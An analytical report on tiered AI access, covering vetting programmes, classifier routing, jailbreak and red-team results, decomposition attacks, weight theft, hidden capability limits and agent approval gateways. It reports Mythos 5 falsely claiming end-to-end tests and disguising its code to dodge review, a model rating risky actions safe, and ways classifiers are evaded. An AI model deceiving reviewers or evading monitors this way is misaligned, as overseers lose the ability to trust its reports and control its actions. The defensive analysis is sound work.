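In June Anthropic decided that its new safeguards were strong enough, and it split the model into Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, who got it without the cybersecurity restrictions. It also planned to give biologists the model without its biology and chemistry restrictions but with the cybersecurity ones still in place. Lifting restrictions one field at a time hinders these users little, since an immunologist rarely needs an exploit and a bank's security team doesn't need to design viruses. It also limits what someone could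 do with a stolen account.

Anthropic has since moved the line between the two versions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, says that the public version could now look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. Anthropic still withheld penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with November's 5.2 models than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocked requests can't confirm this, because it would also occur if the classifiers had become too lenient.

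Outside the restricted fields, the public seems to lose fairly little from the split. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research. The gap was wider for the previous pair on a coding test, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. All of these figures are Anthropic's own.

### Who qualifies for the fuller version?

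Security staff apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic divided into three tiers in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules as they stood in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
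| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests that it has certain security controls. For Red Team Access, these include devices that the organization controls and background checks on staff.

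Anthropic also asks Red Team applicants for evidence that they do this kind of work. A company's own team can show a recognised security certificate for the company, confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance, and supply professional qualifications or a redacted test report. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation in its own name. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and evidence of recent work for a client.

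Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for its clients must apply again for each service, and its clients may receive only finished work that its staff have reviewed. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, explains why the company rejects some applicants. Anthropic considers whether someone might divert the capability or compel the applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Glasswing members moved to the Specialized tier without a new review for current models.

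Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It had enrolled its first participants by September, and researchers could apply by the time of the 5.2 release. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for biology, in which it checks an applicant's identity and affiliation, and whether the proposed research fits the institution's mission. That last check could catch a marketing company asking for help with viruses, but it wouldn't catch a virologist with bad intentions.

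Anthropic's cyber programme also covers Opus and Sonnet, its less capable families of models, because they are catching up. When Anthropic tested whether models could rediscover 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. A developer that splits only its best model between groups of users will soon have an equally skilled one on general sale, so it has to keep extending the split to cheaper models.

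### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, has had two tiers since August 2026. OpenAI introduced them when many defenders were complaining that models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the external filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training.

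OpenAI says it trained the second model because Sol refuses some requests even without the filters, such as a request to attack a live system as a test. Its internal figures show how often. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports these shares of a set of sensitive requests that each model completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed (OpenAI's own figures) |
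|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The requests involved tasks such as chaining several exploits into one attack, bypassing a login, and turning an ordinary user's access into an administrator's. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* instead describes them as the requests defenders usually make when analysing code or looking for flaws, and adds that it could not verify the results. If that description were right, Blue would be almost useless for the work OpenAI recommends it for. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* supports Infosecurity Magazine's account, which also fits OpenAI's name for the measure, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate.

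The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well Blue handles routine defence. For the most sensitive requests, removing the filters raised the rate by only half a percentage point. Most of the remaining barrier is presumably Sol's own training to refuse. Completing a request also takes skill, so greater willingness may not explain the whole rise to 95%.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, first to selected Red customers and then to the rest over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to the whole tier the same day. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High under its framework, but it rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical. The tier could keep the same members while the model available to them became more capable, so OpenAI had to decide again who should have access. Starting with a few customers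 and adding identity and account checks was a reasonable approach.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives the new model's results, which are also self-reported. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench and, according to OpenAI, failed only one, which implies that the test had about 20. GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused all the tasks. On a test of finding weaknesses in websites, which Astra did attempt, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra found 32%. So Red users now get a model that is more skilled as well as less likely to refuse.

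Partitioning does very little to prevent unauthorized conduct by an agent. Vetting a customer doesn't stop the agent from attacking a system outside the agreed test, and an agent in a trusted tier has fewer safeguards. OpenAI tried to address this through training. Without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. But The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the training included a simulation modelled on the July break-in at Hugging Face. If the scope tests resembled that simulation, the score may overstate how well the model behaves in unfamiliar situations.

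### Checking the user and the answer together

Anthropic and OpenAI assign users to tiers in advance. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a more detailed system, in which the developer sorts answers into risk categories and checks whether the user has the right credentials for each.

The proposal is partly a response to decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful question into harmless-looking ones. A model would probably refuse to explain how to modify a virus so that it escapes the immune system. It would be more likely to explain which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and an attacker could assemble what they need from several such answers. A developer that blocks all these questions also blocks students and vaccine researchers. Under Wybitul's system, the question about antibodies would go as follows:

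1. The model begins to answer and activates a small module that holds its knowledge of virology.
2. A mechanism outside the model detects the activation.
3. The mechanism checks whether the user has a verified affiliation with a recognised research institution.
4. If so, the model finishes its answer. If not, it stops, and the user learns which credential is missing.

Most requests would need no credentials, and the developer would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. In borderline cases, the model would finish its answer and the system would keep a more detailed log for review. A third party would verify a user's affiliation through an institutional email address and confirmation from an authorized representative.

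A developer could start with an ordinary classifier that reads the model's answers. But the classifier has to be small to avoid slowing the model down, and a user may get the large model to write in a code that the small one can't read. Wybitul would avoid this by having the model do the classifying itself. Gradient routing would confine virology to one module, and a second training objective would teach a gate to open that module on examples labelled as virology. Because the model needs the module to answer virology questions well, it has an incentive to recognise them, even if the user has disguised them.

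The idea is attractive, but Wybitul presents no experiments. The results from GRAM, the modular system that Roland and colleagues built, don't show that a learned gate would open reliably when an attacker tries to keep it shut. If some virology knowledge leaked into the rest of the model, the model might give a useful answer without opening the gate. Wybitul acknowledges that false alarms and missed cases remain a problem. The system would probably work worst for exploits, since a gate that opens whenever the model reasons about a flaw in code would also open for ordinary bug fixes.

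### What would a thief get?

Partitions protect against people who access the model through the developer. A thief who copies the weights can run them without the developer's account checks or filters, so a partition's value after a theft depends on whether it is built into the weights or into the software around them.

| Arrangement | What separates the users | What the stolen weights provide |
|---|---|---|
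| Fable and Mythos | Classifiers and account checks outside the shared weights | The skills of Mythos, whichever name the copy carries |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Blue | Filters and account checks outside the shared weights | Sol's skills, plus its trained refusals, which the thief can try to remove |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Further training, which produces a second set of weights | From Sol, a model that often refuses; from GPT-5.6-Cyber, one that usually complies |
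| Wybitul's gate | A credential check that responds to a module inside the model | The whole model, including the module, without the check |
| A public copy without the dangerous module | The weights themselves | From the public copy, a model that mostly lacks the skill; from the full copy, everything |

OpenAI's documentation page *Daybreak Blue* lists the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol as the model behind that tier, so the tier is separated by policy rather than weights. The Red tier uses different weights, but this protects only modestly against theft, because a thief could train Sol to stop refusing. Only the last arrangement in the table would leave a thief with a less skilled model, and only if the thief took the public copy. The developer would need to keep the full copy on fewer machines, under tighter security. A system like GRAM offers no such protection if the developer runs every module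 on the same servers and switches some off for the public.

However, splits by policy are much easier to change. In September, Anthropic let the public use its model to look for flaws but reserved exploit writing for vetted users. If that split had been built into the weights, Anthropic would have had to train a new version to change it.

A rival can also copy some of a model's ability through distillation, without stealing its weights. Anthropic says distillers do this on an industrial scale, often with thousands of fake accounts. A policy split helps somewhat against distillation, because Fable's answers should contain very few exploits to learn from. But the copy could still become a much better programmer, and Mythos Preview showed that better programming can bring skill at exploits.

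### What does the split cost defenders?

Jaya Baloo, head of information security at the security firm Aisle, fairly sets out the case for restricting these models in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. A capable model lets people attack systems without years of experience. Restricting it won't stop elite state hackers, who already have the skills, but it can limit the number of capable attackers and gain time.

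She nevertheless thinks the restrictions do more harm than good. Defenders need offensive skills because they can't judge how urgent a flaw is without knowing what an attacker could do with it. They are also constrained by budgets and purchasing rules that attackers don't have. Baloo compares the restrictions to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she says mainly delayed defenders. Small firms and public agencies often can't make up for a missing tool by hiring more people, as a large company can, and small teams also maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on.

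Bianco (2026) makes a related argument in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its main cloud-hosted model refused to help with the forensic work. The staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and most organizations couldn't have switched as quickly. Attackers can choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse from the start. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

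The strength of this argument depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones. If an attacker can download a model that is just as good, the restrictions only hinder people who obey them. Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. But an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. This is thin evidence, since it comes from an anonymous customer through the seller. If the claim is right, it helps both sides of the argument, because attackers and defenders without Mythos would both miss those bugs.

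Anthropic's main reply is that defenders can often benefit from a model without using it directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can write their own instructions to the model. Anthropic therefore put Mythos into Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers on its Enterprise plan can use Claude Security without joining the verification programme, but they can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with other security companies to build Mythos into their products, and it has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI likewise lets approved partners build its cyber models into their products, and has announced a $1 billion initiative to support professionals who protect critical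 infrastructure.

This works well for a hospital that needs a flaw repaired. It would have been less useful to Hugging Face, whose investigators had to ask questions that no product designer had planned for. Anthropic's Defense Access covers incident response, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, so the program helps most if a company applies before an incident.

The complaint about size is partly fair. Anthropic accepts independent researchers for Defense Access and has a separate route to Red Team Access for small testing firms. But a researcher working alone can't get Red Team Access, and background checks and managed devices are a heavier burden for small organizations than for large ones. Access also depended on location at first, when only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1.

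Biologists face a similar disadvantage. In an announcement about support for scientists, Anthropic said that Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug development work. This left researchers with the weaker Opus models unless they were among the first participants in the access programme.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and nationality

Even with careful vetting, a developer learns only who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. VKTR ran a headline about an unauthorized group that reportedly gained access to an Anthropic model days after its launch.

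Anthropic requires approved organizations to use a second login check and to replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will also require Defense Access users to have phishing-resistant logins and will bar them from using long-lived keys. Replacing keys weekly limits how long a stolen one works, but a thief could still do a lot of damage in a few days, since Mythos Preview once built a working exploit overnight.

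A malicious insider is harder to stop because they may pass every check. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default so it can look for misuse, but members of an approved attack team request exploits as part of their job. To tell misuse from legitimate work, Anthropic would have to find out whether the target's owner had agreed to the test, and for this it relies largely on the applicant's word.

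The danger from insiders and stolen accounts also grows as a developer admits more people. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of an account. With *n* independent users, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 7% for a team of 75 and over 99% for 5,000 users. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Vetting alone wouldn't prevent every case in a programme large enough to satisfy Baloo, so the developer would also need to catch misuse quickly.

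Nationality is difficult to check for a different reason. A passship shows an individual applicant's nationality, but Anthropic also accepts a driving licence, which often doesn't. An organization's registration shows where the business is, not where its staff come from. Once Anthropic has approved an organization, an administrator can add users without a new application, although users of the two higher tiers must belong to the team named in the original application. Anthropic may therefore know very little about an individual user even when it knows a lot about their company. This makes it hard to exclude foreign nationals without cutting off everyone else, and may help to explain why Anthropic switched off both models for all customers when the US government ordered such an exclusion in June.

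## How does routing through a safer interface work?

Vetting works for a limited number of professionals, but Anthropic knows almost nothing about most people who use Claude Fable 5, so it has to judge their requests by what they contain. It uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted category. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of leading AI models. When they flag a request, a less capable model usually answers it.

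### One request, from prompt to record

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to turn a crash in Firefox into a working exploit. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and in its launch announcement, Anthropic describes roughly these steps:

1. A probe reads Fable 5's internal activity and looks for signs of a cyberattack. It screens all traffic this way.
2. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a language model trained to recognise harmful cyber use. The two verdicts together determine whether to block the request.
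3. If the request is cleared, Fable 5 answers. If not, Claude Opus 4.8 answers.
4. A notice tells the engineer when Opus has answered.
5. Anthropic keeps the exchange for 30 days.

The second classifier reads only what the probe flags, so it can be larger and slower than a classifier that had to read everything.

The third step differs for developers who reach Fable 5 through their own software. By default, they get a refusal, with a category giving the reason, instead of an answer from Opus. They can send the request to another model themselves or have Anthropic's servers do so automatically.

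The record in the fifth step matters because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic says it uses the stored data to find such attacks and to reduce false alarms, but not to train new models. It also logs each time a staff member looks at the data.

A block can come well into a task. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, the classifiers flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic says the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its offensive tests. Both can be true if the early turns were preparation, such as reading code, though an attacker might find some of that preparation useful.

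Anthropic later used similar routing for its cheaper models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results. An accountant could trigger a fallback by uploading a document with a suspicious passage she hasn't noticed. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until she switches back, and the same passage may trigger another fallback when she does. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

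### The safety margin

No classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic has to choose which mistakes to risk. It blocks some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones, and it calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin. When Fable 5 returned after the June suspension, Anthropic explained that it had set a larger margin for this model than for earlier ones. It also described four categories of cyber use:

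| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
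| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; most blocks are mistakes |

Most of the safety margin falls in the third category. A small firm that wants to know which of its servers are visible from the internet has a good reason to ask, but an attacker choosing a target might ask the same thing. Anthropic isn't very worried about these requests in themselves, but it blocks many of them because some high-risk requests look similar.

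Defenders also use some of the prohibited techniques. A bank's security team might try to evade its own antivirus software to test it. Anthropic blocks help with these techniques anyway because it thinks attackers gain far more from it than defenders do.

The rule for finding flaws is the hardest to apply. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other models could find, since defenders need to fix them, but not flaws that only a top expert or a Mythos-class model would notice. A classifier would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, perhaps before anyone has found it. The cutoff also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

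### The biology update

The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all questions blocked. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, called the blocked range sometimes comically broad. A patient who asked about a blood test could get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people, but developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including users who never ask about biology.

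Biology requests are hard to sort because useful research often involves dangerous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug company might ask how to isolate the same components, but so might someone planning to poison a person.

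In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology requests the classifier should flag, and described the harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could then answer most everyday health questions and help doctors with more clinical work. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

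A classifier can trigger fewer fallbacks because it has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it has been set to flag requests less readily. Only the first change reduces false alarms without letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic says its classifier did get better at making this distinction, and that it checked that the new version still generally flags harmful and dual-use research. But it gave no figure for how often the classifier misses such requests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from this improvement.

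### Why most flagged users are innocent

Even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The second line of the table shows what happens if the false-alarm rate falls by 85%, to 0.75%, while the classifier still catches 99% of attacks.

| False-alarm rate | Malicious sessions diverted | Benign sessions diverted | Share of diverted sessions that are malicious |
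|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 49,995 | About 1 in 506 |
| 0.75% | 99 | 7,499 | About 1 in 77 |

The improvement keeps 42,496 benign sessions from being diverted and lets no additional attacks through. Even at the lower rate, 76 of every 77 diverted sessions are benign, so a developer that banned every flagged user would mostly ban legitimate customers. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is much easier to justify, because legitimate users still get an answer.

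If each flagged session takes five minutes to review, the first classifier creates about 4,200 hours of work and the second about 630. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in hundreds of sessions in a row may start to skim. It makes sense for them to look first at accounts flagged repeatedly, but repeated flags are still weak evidence of bad intent, since a toxicologist may trigger the classifier every day.

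One malicious session gets past the classifier in either case, and an attacker can keep trying. But each failed attempt leaves a flag in the record, which should make the attacker easier to catch unless they spread the attempts over many accounts.

### What does the weaker model change?

How much a fallback lowers performance depends on how much worse the weaker model is at the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding work, Anthropic measured scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. The classifiers interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. But the average fallback rate across ordinary sessions was below 5%, so people who do technical work may trigger the classifiers far more often than the average suggests.

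Anthropic measured the 0.7-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research, so the gap doesn't prove that programmers now lose less performance than before. Such comparisons also leave out some tasks. Anthropic reported no separate Fable 5 score on ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of work.

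The protection a fallback provides also depends on the capability gap between the models. Given known crashes in Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, again in Anthropic's tests. Passing such a request to Opus 4.8 therefore removes most of the help the user would get. But when the task was to reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1%. For that task, the switch makes little difference, and Anthropic has to rely on Opus 4.8's own safeguards.

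A fallback model also has to remain much less capable than the model it replaces. Opus 5.5 became capable enough that Anthropic gave it its own fallbacks, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

### How hard are the classifiers to get past?

Before the launch, Anthropic and several outside groups tried to jailbreak Fable 5. They worried most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all restricted tasks in a field, because an attacker with one doesn't need a new trick for each step.

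- Anthropic and the security company GraySwan ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. Anthropic reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak.
- Anthropic also hired outside red teams, which are groups of experts who attack a system to test it. They found no universal jailbreak for long tasks carried out by agents.
- An unnamed partner tried harmful cyber requests, both plain and disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 complied with none of them.
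- AISI found a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get it through a whole one.

AISI's result is the most informative because it came from a government body and AISI devised its own attacks. It also shows the limits of the partner's test, since a classifier can stop every published attack and still fail against a new one. AISI was still testing when Fable 5 launched, and it warned that the time it had needed did not measure how strong the safeguards were.

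Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it doesn't claim that they are unbreakable. It wants any remaining jailbreak to take enough time and resources that staff notice it before anyone can use it widely. A smaller jailbreak still led to the June suspension, and Anthropic added a classifier before Fable 5 returned.

After that episode, Anthropic proposed a scale for jailbreaks from 0 to 4, so that developers and governments could agree on how serious one is. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used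 software, would have been serious before the flaw became known in 2021, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The draft is useful, but Anthropic wrote it soon after a dispute in which it had argued that a jailbreak revealed little, and the scale would support that argument.

### Harmful projects made of innocent requests

Classifiers are also vulnerable to decomposition attacks, in which an attacker splits a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. A classifier that checks one request at a time has nothing to flag.

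Anthropic runs its classifiers on the whole conversation and weighted their training data towards long tasks. This helps when the pieces of an attacker's project appear in one conversation. If the attacker starts a new conversation for each piece, Anthropic has to connect the pieces later from its stored data. This is harder if the attacker uses several accounts, and Anthropic may have deleted the early pieces if the project lasts longer than 30 days.

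Attackers can combine models too. They might give Fable 5 the difficult parts that look innocent and use an open-weight model for the parts that Fable's classifiers would catch. Participants in the bug bounty could similarly use other models as long as Fable 5 did the key intellectual work, which made the test more realistic than one confined to a single chat.

A wider safety margin catches more of the steps that make up a dangerous task, but it also catches more requests from innocent users. If the dangerous step needs a skill that only the strongest model has, the developer can concentrate on that step and give up some of the protection elsewhere. It can't do this when every step is easy and the danger lies only in combining them.

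### The dispute over hidden limits

According to Fable 5's 319-page system card, the model would give weaker help with building leading AI models without telling the user. AI researchers discovered this hidden safeguard on the day Fable 5 launched. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The safeguard did not switch the user to another model, so Fable 5 still answered, but less well than it could have.

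Anthropic's statements about the safeguard concern "frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic feared that Fable 5 would speed up rival developers who might not have comparable safeguards. WinBuzzer (2026) described the safeguard as a measure against distillation, but the system card lists distillation separately.

Critics included people who usually support AI safety measures. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, said he was appalled that Anthropic could underhandedly withdraw access to leading models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

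Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so a developer needs time to make it robust. Hiding the safeguard meant it could be narrower, which let Anthropic launch sooner with very few false alarms. Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff and said flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The system card's list of changes for 11 June confirms that Anthropic replaced the description of the hidden safeguard with a description of the fallback.

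Secrecy has some security benefit, because an attacker who sees a notice learns that an attempt has failed, and one who sees a refusal with a category also learns why. Anthropic partly counters this on Opus 5 and 5.5 by charging for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered. This makes repeated probing more expensive, but it also means that innocent users pay for some false alarms.

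But hidden limits also damage trust in the answers they don't affect. Suppose an engineer asks why her training run is slow and gets a plausible but poor answer. She can't tell whether the problem is hard, the model has made a mistake, or a safeguard has interfered. She might spend days following bad advice. Users whose answers are unaffected would have the same doubt, because they couldn't check either. Anthropic would also learn less about its false alarms, since people can't report a block they don't know about.

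Hidden limits are worse still for research. A scientist comparing models on AI engineering might publish a low score for Fable 5 that partly reflects the safeguard. A second team that words its questions differently might trigger the safeguard less often and get a higher score, with no way to explain the difference. When fallbacks are visible, researchers can count them and report them with the result, as Anthropic did with the 20.9% on Terminal-Bench.

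Making the limit visible didn't settle whether Anthropic should have it. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Fortune (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, who proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy, in which the company with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier AI work but everyone else could. Anthropic kept the restriction and later applied a similar one to Opus 5.5.

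### Letting an agent propose actions but not carry them out

Fable 5's classifiers detect dangerous subjects, so they offer little protection against an agent that deletes the wrong records during ordinary office work. A developer or customer can control the agent's actions by having it propose each one to a separate gateway, which either carries it out or blocks it.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that compares each action the agent proposes with what the user asked for. The gateway first turns the user's message into a short-lived "intent certificate", which lists the permitted kinds of action, the records involved and the largest acceptable effect. It uses only the user's own message, so an instruction hidden in an attachment can't add anything to the certificate. The certificate also can't grant permissions the agent doesn't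 already have.

For each proposal, the gateway can refuse, ask the user to clarify, save a draft, calculate the effects without carrying them out, ask for confirmation, or execute the action. It follows a fail-closed rule, which means that doubt leads to less authority:

Risk(t, x, ê) > θ, or γ < γ_min, or the effect has no firm bound ⇒ no immediate execution

Here t is the tool, x is the content of the request, and ê is a cautious estimate of the effect. θ is the highest risk the gateway accepts without review, γ is its confidence that it has understood the user, and γ_min is the lowest confidence it accepts. Any one of the three conditions prevents immediate execution.

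Suppose a user asks an agent to delete record 123. Deletion is high-risk, so the gateway first calculates what it would affect, stores a digital fingerprint of the exact deletion proposed, and asks the user to confirm. If the agent changes the target to record 124 after the calculation, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gateway blocks the deletion.

Zhu and Wang tested the gateway with three open-weight models on invented office tasks. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts but carried out no unsafe action. In 24 of the 40, the agent had inflated an amount. For example, a request to record 23.50 might become a draft for 2,350. The certificate should have ruled this out, but the model that wrote it had left out the limit or made it too loose.

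The agents took no unsafe actions, but this is less impressive because they also completed none of the 108 harmless trials without review. They produced a reviewable draft in 36 of them. In 67 others, the agent made a malformed request, so the models caused more of the failures than the gateway did. When Zhu and Wang rescored the trials under their strictest rules for certificates, no unsafe drafts remained, but the number of harmless drafts fell from 36 to 15.

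The experiment also shows why the model shouldn't decide which of its actions need approval. In a separate test, one of the three models labelled 86% of high-risk requests as suitable for immediate execution. The gateway is designed to overrule such labels.

### When people approve too much or understand too little

Sending risky actions to a person for approval works only if the person pays attention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an employee reviews 100 drafts a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. She will see a harmful draft about once every 100 working days, and after approving thousands of good ones, she may well approve it out of habit. According to Zhu and Wang, an attacker can cause this approval fatigue deliberately by flooding reviewers with plausible drafts. They recommend limiting the number of drafts and counting a bad draft as a failure even if nobody approves it.

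A good filter can reduce the number of drafts people have to review. In a test with scripted proposals, the gateway without certificates turned all 132 proposals that reached it into drafts. With certificates written in advance by the researchers, only 44 became drafts. Neither version carried out an unsafe action, so the certificates' main benefit was less review work. Certificates written by a model would probably help less, because the models in the study often got the limits wrong.

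Even an attentive reviewer may be unable to judge the proposal. Almost anyone can spot the difference between 2,350 and 23.50 if the screen shows the draft next to the original request, but far fewer people can tell whether a long change to a program's memory handling is safe. The problem gets worse as the system becomes more capable, because the reviewer's skill doesn't grow with it.

A reviewer also can't rely on the agent's own description of its work. The system card for Mythos 5 describes cases from Anthropic's internal use in which the model said it had tested something end to end when it hadn't, and tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. It is safer to have the gateway calculate a change's effects, or to run the change on a copy of the system first, and show the reviewer the results.

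Approval also has to come from the right person. A user can stop an agent from deleting the wrong record, but a malicious user will approve the attack they asked for. A company worried about misuse by its staff therefore needs a second person to approve high-risk actions, and that person has to understand them. If nobody available can judge what a proposed action would do, the company can refuse it, as it would an action whose effect has no firm limit.

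## What does freezing the system achieve, and what does it cost?

If nobody can yet judge an AI system as a whole, a company can freeze it. This works even if nobody knows exactly what is wrong, because a model that isn't running can't write an exploit or break into a server. But companies rarely freeze everything, and they eventually want to restart what they froze.

### Four things to freeze

A developer can freeze training, internal use, public release or existing public access. Stopping one of these doesn't stop the others.

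- A freeze on training keeps the model from gaining skills. It also stops whatever the model does while it trains. This matters in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model practises tasks, often with working tools, and learns from its scores. Copies saved before the freeze still work.
- A freeze on internal use stops the developer's own staff and automated systems from running the model, while customers keep whatever is already on sale. OpenAI set up a check of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone could use it inside the company.
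- A freeze on release keeps a new model away from outsiders, but the developer can go on training it and using it.
- A freeze on existing access takes a model away from people who already use it. The developer keeps the weights and can continue its research.

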